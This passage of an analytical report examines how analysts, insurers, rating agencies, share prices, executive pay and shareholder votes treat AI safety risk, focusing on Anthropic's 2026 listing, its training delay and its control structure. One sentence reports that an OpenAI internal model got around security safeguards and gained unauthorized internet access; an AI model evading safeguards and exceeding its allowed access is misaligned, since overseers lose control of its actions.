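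Other firms didn't have to wait, and Pierre Ferragu of New Street Research rated Anthropic a buy before trading began (Baystreet.ca, *Anthropic's Stock Receives Buy Rating Ahead Of IPO*). Needham, Wedbush and Canaccord followed within a week of the listing, with targets of $150, $120 and $135. *Wall Street calls Anthropic 'a steal' and 'generational opportunity'* (Chittum, 2026) quotes analysts who pointed to the growth of AI coding tools, the size of the market and how early businesses are in adopting the technology. The skeptic in the article, Ken Mahoney of Mahoney Asset Management, worries about infrastructure costs. He cited an estimate that Anthropic would need more than $600 billion of annual revenue to earn an adequate return on its commitments.

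By December 1, at least a dozen analysts recommended buying Anthropic's stock, three were neutral and none recommended selling, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). One of them, Rob Oliver of Baird, called the company a "vehicle for our boldest dreams and deepest fears", but the arguments MarketWatch quotes from his note are all about Anthropic's promise, chiefly its popularity with business customers.

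Ygal Arounian of Wedbush assessed a safety decision by its effect on sales. After Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, Arounian told clients he expected no "material impacts" on revenue, though a longer delay could change that.

News stories quote only a few lines of each note. The full notes may include more about safety, since the FINRA rule requires analysts who publish a target price to fairly present the risks to it. But an analyst can list a risk without changing the target, so a reader has to check the forecast and the discount rate to see whether the analyst priced it in.

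### Rating agencies

Rating agencies judge whether a borrower will repay its debts. They don't share in a company's success, so they ought to pay more attention to disasters than share analysts do. Their best-known warnings on AI have been about borrowing. Moody's and S&P both had Oracle on a negative outlook by late 2025, largely because of its spending on data centers.

The 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit bureau, shows how a safety failure can affect a company's credit outlook. Hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people. Moody's changed its outlook on Equifax to negative in May 2019, nearly two years after the theft, when the company had set aside roughly $690 million for the resulting lawsuits and fines. No agency appears to have done the same over an AI accident, and this precedent suggests that an agency would be more likely to respond to the financial losses from an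 accident than to the risk of one.

### Why insurers started excluding AI

Insurers have to account for liability because they sell coverage against it. If a chatbot's advice injures a customer, the insurer may have to pay under the company's general liability policy, even if the policy doesn't mention AI.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI losses. WR Berkley's exclusion was the broadest, applying to claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. It was meant for policies that protect directors and professional firms, and it extended to a company's own statements about AI. Under such a clause, the company or its directors would have to pay for shareholder suits like the one over Apple's Siri. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions.

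Verisk, which drafts the standard policy wording many US insurers use, issued exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026. The widest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for defamation and similar harms. Verisk defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, which includes almost any chatbot. Because the exclusions are optional, their release doesn't show how many customers have lost cover.

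The insurers gave two main reasons. Mosaic, a specialist insurer, told the newspaper that the output of large language models was too much of a black box to underwrite. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon was more worried about many claims arriving at once. He said the industry could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not one provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses.

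Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million AI claim in a year. It should expect $100 million in claims. If the businesses' accidents are unrelated, the total will almost always fall between $70 million and $130 million, so the insurer can set a premium with confidence. But if all 10,000 use the same model and claims come only when that model fails, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, even though the average is still $100 million a year. Home insurance excludes war and nuclear accidents largely because they can also cause many claims at once.

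Some insurers instead chose to cover AI failures. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began backing policies from Armilla, a start-up that tests a customer's AI system first and pays out if its performance later falls well below the tested level. These policies come closer than any analyst's note to pricing how well a particular system behaves. They work best for gradual, measurable failures, such as a chatbot that gives more wrong answers than it used to.

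### What each side leaves out

Analysts and insurers can reasonably treat the same risk differently. Suppose the invented developer faces a 1% chance each year of a $3 billion claim that no policy covers. The expected cost is $30 million a year, or half a percent of its cash, which takes 50 cents off a $100 share. An analyst can reasonably ignore that. An insurer that covered the risk for $10 million a year would lose an average of $20 million a year, and a single claim would equal 300 years of premiums.

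The exclusions do move losses towards shareholders, though. When an insurer adds one at renewal, the policyholder pays the next chatbot claim out of its own profits, so a careful analyst would lower the forecast a little. Anthropic has warned that insurers may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. None of the analysts Chittum and MarketWatch quote on Anthropic mentions insurance.

The largest gap is in medium-sized accidents, such as a fault in one popular model that harms the customers of several thousand businesses in the same week. Insurers exclude these accidents because so many claims would arrive at once. Analysts can't justify ignoring them as they can extinction, because investors would survive and companies that used a different model would be spared. An analyst could compare companies by which model they depend on and whether their insurance still covers its failures, but companies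 rarely publish the wording of their policies.

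## Anthropic's share sale and its training delay

Analysts could leave accidents out of their forecasts, but investors who bought Anthropic's shares paid one price for the whole company, including its risks. On November 18, 2026, Anthropic and its banks set that price at $83 a share, above the range they had given buyers. On November 30, the company announced that it had postponed training its next model for safety reasons, and its shares rose almost 16% that day. If the announcement caused the rise, executives at other companies could cite it as evidence that the market rewards caution.

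### The first day of trading

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq just before noon on November 19. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports first trades above $111, a third more than the offer price of $83. Within minutes the shares fell well below $100, before settling at around $97. At that price, investors who got shares in the offering were up 17%, while those who bought in the first trades had lost about 13%.

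Published figures for the sum raised and the company's value differ. Two days before the listing, ABC News' *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the likely proceeds at more than $60 billion. The agency's later report, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), gives $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. The $81 billion figure is the right one, because the earlier figure was a forecast made before the shares were priced. At $83 a share, Anthropic must have sold about 976 million shares, or 5.4% of the company.

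Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) values the whole company at $1.5 trillion at the offer price, which implies about 18 billion shares. At $97 each, those shares were worth about $1.75 trillion, which matches the value at the end of the first day in ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Tangermann's figure of over $1.3 trillion doesn't fit, because it would make the company worth only $1.1 trillion at the offer price. He may have used a data service that leaves out shares that don't trade, such as the founders'.

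The press judged the sale mostly in financial terms. The "AI fears" in the Associated Press headline are mainly about a bubble in AI shares. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had fallen 15.5% in one day in October because investors doubted that it could borrow cheaply enough to grow. Nvidia lost 4% on the Monday before the listing, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left abruptly over a personal scandal.

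Anthropic itself had $6.2 billion of debt, compared with the $900 billion it had agreed to spend on computing and infrastructure. Other readers of the prospectus put that spending at $750 billion to $800 billion, perhaps because they counted fewer of the company's leases. About $70 billion of the spending is due within twelve months, and the money from the share sale would cover roughly fourteen months at that rate.

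Anthropic had a political reason to hurry its share sale. Democrats who had campaigned against data centers were about to take control of Congress, and Texas and Georgia had just elected governors who promised to stop new construction. ABC News suggested that Anthropic might be betting on selling its shares before the crackdown began.

Tangermann did bring up extinction, calling the prospectus's warning a "striking admission" for a company that wants shareholders' trust. He treated it as a problem for the share sale, as several writers had in September. There is no sign in the price that the warning put buyers off, since Anthropic sold its shares above the expected range three weeks after newspapers had widely quoted the warning. But the sale valued the company well below the $2 trillion that bankers had discussed in September, and nobody can tell how much of that difference, if any, reflects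 the danger.

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei told CNBC that AI progress was like a car that used to do 60 miles an hour and could now do 200. He said Anthropic would drive at 90 and use the rest of its capacity to do so safely. In that comparison, the company would still be going 50% faster than before. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had recently examined Anthropic from the inside, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

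### What Anthropic postponed and what it didn't

Buyers had some notice of a delay before November 30. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), published on the day of the listing, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model while it improved its defenses against theft of the model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them has the model. The company also warned that such measures could slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth, which is an example of the cost frame.

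This is probably the delay that Amodei announced eleven days later, since the stage of training, the main reason and the approximate length all match. The delay had already happened, so Anthropic's lawyers could disclose it without making a forecast, and Section 11 gave them a strong reason to do so.

Amodei gave a fuller account in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay on his personal website. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and Anthropic will wait longer if it hasn't made enough progress by then. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, nor any credible concern that one had occurred.

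| Activity | After November 30 |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | Starts in January at the earliest |
| General release of new frontier models | Paused while safeguards catch up |
| Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Only after 14 days, as an experiment |
| Sale of current Claude models | Continues |
| Other research and development | Continues |

Anthropic also moved staff. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical employees had already moved from model-building teams to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others, including senior leaders, were following them. These employees cost the same wherever they work, so the transfers won't show up as an expense in Anthropic's accounts, but they slow progress on its products.

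Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He did not estimate the lost revenue, and wrote only that Anthropic had "given up revenue" or part of its commercial lead many times.

Some readers doubted that the company was giving up much this time. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) is a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. In the comments, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and was moving its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover to keep racing.

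Outsiders can't check the training schedule, but Anthropic's listing has made it riskier for the company to misrepresent it. The safe harbor for forward-looking statements can protect the January date, but not the statement that no incident prompted the delay. Shareholders could sue if that statement was a lie that affected the share price.

According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), OpenAI had already postponed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary caution, because OpenAI was responding to a failure. But both companies lost time this autumn.

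### What the headlines picked out

News outlets differed on which of Amodei's decisions to lead with. Axios and the Associated Press led with the training delay, as did Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The word "slips" makes a deliberate decision sound like a missed deadline. The Associated Press phrase "over safety concerns" could instead lead a hurried reader to think that something had gone wrong.

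Reuters emphasized the 14-day wait in a story that BNN Bloomberg published in Canada as *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). TechCrunch paired the delay with Amodei's request for legislation in a headline that Slashdot repeated, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). CNN led with the pause in releases in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

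Eadicicco made the best choice for investors. A model that enters pretraining in January could not go on sale until months later, whereas the pause on general release may hold back models Anthropic has already trained. Most headlines therefore featured the training delay, which would take longer to hurt sales.

Fortune published Nolan's story with two headlines. The one for search engines and social media ends "but its shares jump on the news", while the one on the page mentions the "blockbuster IPO" instead. "But" implies that safety would be expected to cost shareholders money, and "on the news" implies that the delay caused the rise. The story appeared at 10:33 a.m., about an hour after trading began. Nolan's own sentence is more careful, placing the rise after the announcement without giving a cause.

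Other outlets linked the two events more loosely or not at all. The headline of *Aufgrund von Sicherheitsbedenken verschiebt Anthropic den Start des Vortrainings* (2026), on a German investor site, connects the safety delay to returning enthusiasm on the stock exchange with the word "while". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO's Federal AI Proposal* (2026) ties the rise to the legislative plan. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026), a report on the whole market, lists Anthropic's gain among those of other AI and memory-chip shares and does not mention the delay.

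### The abnormal return

Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on November 30, up $14.57 (15.86%). TMTPost (2026), a Chinese technology news site, notes that this was their highest close since the listing. EconoTimes gives a close of $102.32, but it published the figure at 1:27 p.m. New York time, more than two hours before trading ended.

| Time | Share price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| November 18, offer | $83.00 | |
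| November 19, after the first trades | About $97 | |
| November 25, close | About $82.79 | |
| November 27, close | $91.88 | +10.98% in a day |
| November 30, open | $96.63 | +5.2% since the last close |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | +15.86% in a day |

The November 25 price is the next close divided by 1.1098. By that calculation, the shares had fallen slightly below the offer price the day before the market closed for Thanksgiving.

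The S&P 500 rose 0.65% on November 30. Anthropic's shares are too new to show how strongly they follow the market, so that value has to be a guess. If they move twice as much as the market, as a volatile technology share might, and would otherwise be flat, then:

abnormal return = 15.86% − (0 + 2 × 0.65%) = 14.56%

The result is 15.2% with a multiplier of one and 13.9% with a multiplier of three, so the guess about the multiplier makes little difference. The Nasdaq index rose more, by 1.45%, but it presumably includes Anthropic, so using it would understate the result.

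An ordinary day is much harder to define for this share. Anthropic had traded for only six sessions before the announcement, and the first was the chaotic day of the listing. Over the next four sessions the shares lost about 15%, an average of roughly 4% a day. Most stocks move no more than 2% on an average day, according to ABC News. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reported the shares' best day so far, November 27, when the S&P 500 gained 1.61%. The same formula gives an abnormal return of about 7.8% for that day, when there was no announcement about training.

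A rise of 14.6% is still large compared with these movements, so something about Anthropic, or about AI companies generally, probably caused most of it. But the rise also reflects the many other things investors learned between Friday evening and Monday afternoon.

Over the weekend, AI industry insiders shared rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Nolan reports that the company had not confirmed the rumors and that some experts thought they were overblown. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on cryptography that each had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. Investors who believed the rumors on November 30 were therefore largely right and had reason to think Anthropic's unreleased models were more capable than the public knew.

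Investors learned all at once from Amodei's essay about the training delay, the pause in releases, the 14-day wait, the staff transfers and a detailed plan for federal law. A daily share price reflects only their combined reaction to this news. The legislative plan alone could plausibly have raised the price, because rules that slowed every developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of Anthropic's caution.

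### Why the shares may have risen

Amodei has long argued that caution can be good for business. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he described the company's aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". His evidence, in the November essay, is mostly about hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. He adds that something similar "sometimes" happens with customers, a weaker claim than an investor would want.

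If investors had rewarded the delay for this reason, most of the rise should have come as soon as they could trade on the news. Axios first published its story at 9:07 a.m., 23 minutes before the market opened, yet only about a third of the day's gain was in the opening price. Many investors trade on headlines within seconds, though others may have needed time to read an essay of more than 4,000 words. If this explanation were right, analysts should also have raised their forecasts or lowered their discount rates because of safety, but none of those quoted in the press has done so.

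Alphabet's gain also fits this explanation poorly. Its shares rose 7.35% the same day, after the investment bank Jefferies ranked its Gemini Neon model among the best available, so in that case, at least, investors were rewarding capability.

A simpler possibility is that the delay was too small to matter to the share price. If every dollar Anthropic will ever earn for its shareholders arrived six weeks late and nothing else changed, the company's value would fall by 1.3%, or about $22 billion, at the 12% discount rate that PitchBook's analyst used. The real loss could be smaller because current models remain available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), or larger if customers left for a rival with a better model. But a 1.3% loss would be hard to detect in a share that moves 4% on an ordinary day, and Wedbush's analyst expected no material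 effect on revenue.

Chip makers' share prices support this view. They fell sharply in September, when investors took the talk of a slowdown seriously, but the main chip index rose 2.74% on November 30. Nvidia fell more than 2% early in the session but closed 1.37% higher, so some investors may have worried briefly.

Safety forecasters also thought the training delay would have little effect. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that models how fast AI will advance, welcomed the essay but estimated with a model that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is far shorter than six weeks because staff can keep improving their methods and existing models during the delay, which should let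 the postponed training run start from a better position.

The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. Their result depends on the same assumptions, so it doesn't independently confirm Lifland's.

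Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was not impressed by the training delay. He had earlier compared the industry to a car doing 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 85.

These estimates measure how long the world has to prepare, but shareholders care about sales. A delay that gives society three more days could still lose Anthropic a large contract, and the pause in releases could cost it even more. Lifland's estimate also weakens the case for safety as an advantage. If the delay changes the danger so little, customers who reward it are rewarding the company's reputation for care more than any real reduction in risk.

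A delay too small to matter can explain why the shares didn't fall, but not why they rose 16%. The best candidate for the rise is unrelated news, the rumors about encryption. If those rumors moved prices, cybersecurity companies should have gained, because their customers would need new protection, and businesses tied to cryptocurrencies should have lost, because cryptocurrencies depend on the same kind of mathematics as encryption. Palo Alto Networks rose 10.14% and CrowdStrike 8.31%. Cryptocurrency-linked shares fell, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

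| Explanation | What else should have happened | What did happen |
|---|---|---|
| Investors value safety | Most of the gain at the open; higher forecasts because of safety | A third of the gain at the open; no such forecasts in the press |
| The delay was too small to matter | Steady chip shares; unchanged revenue forecasts | Chip shares rose; Wedbush expected no material effect |
| Unrelated news | Gains before the announcement; gains for cybersecurity; losses for cryptocurrency businesses | All three |

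The evidence for unrelated news also has weaknesses. Cybersecurity shares had jumped in September too, after Amodei warned about AI agents taking over the internet, so his new essay could have lifted them without the rumors. Friday's gain came before most of the weekend's talk and may have been a rebound, since the shares had just dipped below their offer price and analysts had begun to recommend them. Many AI shares were also recovering from a bad month.

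Even so, more of the facts suggest that investors mostly ignored the delay than that they rewarded Anthropic for caution. They were buying AI shares that day and had heard that Anthropic's models could break codes. A reward for caution may have contributed to the rise, but the prices can be explained without it.

January may offer a cleaner test if Anthropic announces a longer delay on a day with no other news about the company. By then, researchers will have about thirty more trading days of data on how its shares normally move. A clear rise would be good evidence that investors value the caution, while a clear fall would show that they had merely considered a six-week delay tolerable.

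## Executive pay, shareholder votes and founder control

Other companies could draw no clear lesson about caution from the rise in Anthropic's shares. Investors also influence companies more slowly, through the forecasts executives try to meet, the pay plans boards write and annual shareholder votes. But at Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic, founders hold enough votes to defeat almost any shareholder proposal.

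### Quarterly forecasts

In late 2003, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives about how they make decisions on reported earnings, and interviewed 20 more in depth. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005) reports that most would pass up a worthwhile project if starting it meant missing analysts' average forecast for the quarter. 78% would sacrifice long-term value to keep earnings smooth, and about 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet a target.

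Safety testing is discretionary in the same way. If a developer with a billion shares is on course to miss its profit forecast by two cents a share, it needs another $20 million to meet it, ignoring tax. It could save some of that by cutting two weeks from the testing of its next model. Analysts would see that it had met the forecast but not how, because companies like Alphabet don't report safety spending separately.

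The survey recorded what executives said they would do, which is weaker evidence than what they did. It also came soon after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom had led to a stricter law, which may be why executives preferred cutting real spending to adjusting the accounts within the rules. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, a follow-up by the same researchers, concluded that companies chasing earnings targets destroy more value than the big frauds of the time, though a questionnaire is weak support for such a strong claim.

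Later studies looked at companies' behavior, including share buybacks, which raise earnings per share by reducing the number of shares. Almeida, Fos and Kronlund (2016) found that companies that would otherwise have narrowly missed their earnings forecast were much more likely to buy back shares than companies that would have narrowly met it, and they went on to cut jobs and investment. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015) found that listed US companies invest less than similar private ones. Steven Kaplan of the University of Chicago (2018) is skeptical, noting that critics have accused American companies of short-termism since the early 1980s, yet corporate profits, which should have suffered by then, were near record highs.

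The AI boom supports Kaplan's view that short-termism is less common than critics think. Alphabet planned to double its capital investment in 2026, and investors complained but did not stop it. They will wait years for a return if they expect a large one. But safety testing brings in no sales of its own, so a finance chief may see it as closer to maintenance than to a new data center. The survey's warning could therefore apply to safety even if Kaplan is right.

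*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), a Fortune commentary by an expert on AI standards, proposes that before a board approves a launch, the finance chief should calculate how a 90-day delay would affect the company's bills, customer obligations, cash and executive pay. If the delay would cause a crisis, the commentary argues, the safety team's power to stop a launch has little practical value.

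### Pay tied to security

Microsoft made the best-known attempt to tie executive pay to a safety goal, after the 2023 breach of US officials' email. In June 2024 its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that one-third of the individual performance part of senior leaders' bonuses would depend only on cybersecurity.

Fintool's *Judson Althoff*, a profile of the head of Microsoft's commercial business, covers his bonus for the financial year that ended in June 2025. Half of the bonus depended on revenue and operating income, and half on goals for security, for products and customers, and for culture. Althoff earned 117% of target on the financial half and 156.67% on the other, for a total of about $3.4 million against a target of $2.5 million. Fintool gives one score for all three groups of goals, so it doesn't show how well he did on security.

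If security counted for a third of the second half of the bonus, it accounted for a sixth of the whole bonus, or about $414,000 of Althoff's target. Its effect on total pay is smaller because Microsoft pays its leaders mostly in shares. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, received about $96 million that year, about $84 million of it in shares. Security probably determined less than 2% of his pay.

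In 2024 Nadella asked the board to reduce his bonus because of the security failures, and the board used its discretion to roughly halve the payment to $5.2 million. A failing grade on security would have cost him less under the later formula.

None of this rewards AI safety beyond security against attackers. No large listed AI developer appears to have published a bonus plan tied to the safety of its models. Alphabet dropped its senior vice presidents' cash bonus in February 2025 and moved the money into performance-based shares, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis on sec-api.io, which sells filing data.

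A good safety measure for executive pay would be hard to write. A bonus for having few incidents would reward managers for not reporting them, and a bonus for completing tests would reward managers for choosing easy tests. A penalty for releasing a model without the required approvals would be harder to game, and is close to what Sharma recommends.

Any bonus would be small next to the shares Anthropic's founders already own. Each co-founder holds about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the November 30 closing price, those shares are worth about $25.5 billion, so a 1% move in the price changes each founder's holding by about $255 million. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their incentive to raise the share price but does not remove it.

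### What shareholders asked and how they voted

Shareholders with a modest stake in a US company can put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. Most are requests for a report, and the board can usually ignore them even if they pass.

In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the US labor federation, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and publish any ethical guidelines. SEC staff refused to let Apple leave the proposal off the ballot. Apple's board argued that a report this broad could reveal strategic plans to competitors. The proposal lost with 37.5% of the vote, and a similar one at Netflix received about 43%.

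In December 2024, about 36% of votes at Microsoft's shareholder meeting supported a proposal for a report on the data the company uses to train AI, while fewer than 20% supported one on AI-generated misinformation. The ballot a year later (Microsoft, 2025) included a proposal for a report on the risks of censorship in generative AI, and that proposal also lost.

Support for AI proposals fell quickly at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, the companies that receive the most proposals. It averaged 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. The number of proposals reached double figures for the first time in 2026.

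General fatigue with shareholder proposals explains part of the decline. Fenwick's *2025 Proxy Results* (2025) reports that average support for all shareholder proposals at Silicon Valley's 150 largest listed companies fell from 20.4% to 18.0% in 2025. But support for AI proposals at the three giants fell by more than half that year, so fund managers may also have found the requests less useful or concluded that the companies already had policies.

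The AI proposal with the most shareholder support in 2026 asked Alphabet, Amazon and Meta how they would keep their climate promises despite AI's growing energy demand. According to Insurance Journal (2026), all three boards replied that they already disclose enough. The proposal received 18.4% of the vote at Amazon, down from 20.1% a year earlier, but 7.4% at Alphabet and 6.9% at Meta. An Amazon proposal for an AI advisory council representing workers received 0.001%.

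Alphabet's ballot shows the range of requests and replies. The last column estimates support without the insiders' special shares.

| Request to Alphabet, June 2026 | Board's reply | Support | Estimate without insiders' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | Existing frameworks provide comprehensive oversight | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | The company's AI Principles already reduce the risk | 9.3% | 28.6% |
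| Make the audit committee responsible for AI | The board has technical knowledge and a new risk committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI development | Sustainability reports already cover it | 1.5% | 4.6% |

The estimate assumes that every special share voted with the board. On that assumption, outside shareholders cast 1.51 billion of their 4.01 billion votes for the proposal on training data, or just under 38%. These figures are upper limits, because outside support was lower if some insiders didn't vote or voted for a proposal.

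The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed the training data proposal. It asked Alphabet to assess the risks that improper data use poses to its "operations and finances, and to public welfare". Covering public welfare would mean reporting on harm to outsiders, which US law doesn't generally require.

None of the proposals described here covered the dangers that Alphabet's David Bledin discussed in November, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The companies held their votes in May and June, before the September extinction warnings, so the 2027 season will be the first to show whether shareholders want to vote on such dangers.

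These votes have changed little. Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee of its board in October 2025, then cited it in opposing the audit committee proposal and arguing that AI needed no further oversight. The analysis on sec-api.io calls this the only proposal that can be said to have moved the company, but a lawsuit is a more likely cause. Earlier in 2025, Alphabet had agreed to set up a separate risk and compliance committee to settle a shareholder suit over its antitrust problems. The committee met once in 2025.

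The training data proposal may not return to the ballot in 2027. SEC rules let a company leave out a proposal that shareholders have voted on twice in five years if it received less than 15% of the vote the last time, and this one has received about 12% twice. The same analysis says it won enough votes to return, which appears to be a mistake.

Companies also have more freedom to exclude shareholder proposals, because SEC staff stopped reviewing most disputes over exclusions for the 2026 season. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals, and four of them still went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. Mayer Brown lawyers Zepralka, Perry and colleagues (2026) warn in *The 2026 Proxy Season* that the season was too unusual to be a reliable guide to future ones.

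### Directors with AI expertise

Shareholders who vote against these proposals are relying on directors to oversee AI. According to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), the share of directors with disclosed AI expertise was only 2.7% in 2025, up from 1.5% in 2021. Over the same period, the share with disclosed cybersecurity expertise rose from 15% to 27%, and the share with disclosed technology expertise rose from 20% to 51%.

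The release is inconsistent about whether the technology figure is a share of directors or of companies. The AI figure means roughly 150 people if it refers to directors, or 13 or 14 boards if it refers to companies. The number is small either way, but it includes only the skills that companies disclose, and a retired computer scientist may understand AI well without the company listing it.

Of the 130 executives in the Board's survey, 23% called their own board highly fluent in AI, and 25% said it had little or no fluency. Only 21% said their company planned to add directors with AI or technology expertise. A board without such directors depends on managers, who have a quarterly forecast to meet, to tell it whether a model is ready.

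### Founders' votes at Alphabet and Meta

At Alphabet, Class A shares carry one vote and Class C shares carry none. Insiders hold almost all the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and don't trade. These make up 6.9% of the company's shares but 58.9% of its votes. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7% of the votes. At Meta, Glass Lewis puts Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes at 60.8%, so he can defeat any shareholder proposal alone.

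The founders' votes defeated proposals at Alphabet and Meta to end their extra voting power. Alphabet's proposal to give every share one vote received 31%, or about 96% with Class B shares excluded, according to the sec-api.io analysis. A similar proposal at Meta received 26.5%. Glass Lewis says a majority of outside shareholders supported the change at both companies.

Executives at these companies have less to fear from impatient investors than the finance chiefs in the 2003 survey did. That could protect safety spending, but it does not require executives to spend on safety. Zuckerberg's votes protect him whether he spends more or less on child safety than investors want.

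Founder control hasn't been bad for shareholders on average. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter showing that technology companies that went public since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The share structure may not have caused these returns, because the strongest companies can probably demand special shares from investors who want to buy in anyway. The returns also don't measure harm to people other than shareholders.

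### How control works at Anthropic

Anthropic's structure divides power between its founders and a trust whose members hold no stake in the company. It uses five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Vote | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote each, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
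| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote decides most questions put to shareholders and elects three of the seven directors. Because the single Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, the founders choose all three. Selling more shares to the public doesn't reduce that percentage, and a founder who gives away nearly all of their stock still has a say in these votes.

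Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the Class F share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Two of the seven, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are siblings. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors, although one of those seats requires additional approval. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, for one-year terms they can renew without limit. When Anthropic published its prospectus, four of the five trustee positions were held by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist.

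On its prospectus cover, Anthropic describes the trustees as experts in fields that include AI safety. None of the four is known mainly for AI safety work, which supports Mowshowitz's view that the trust is a good-governance body rather than a safety body.

The trust influences a particular model only indirectly. It elects directors, who supervise the executives, who decide how to build and release Claude. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the prospectus says the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can stop company decisions. The two accounts can both be true if the trust acts through the directors it elects.

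Even that power was limited before the listing. One of the trust's four board seats was empty in October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie on the board. If the directors had split three to three over whether to overrule Amodei, his tie-breaking vote would have decided the dispute, unless he had a conflict of interest.

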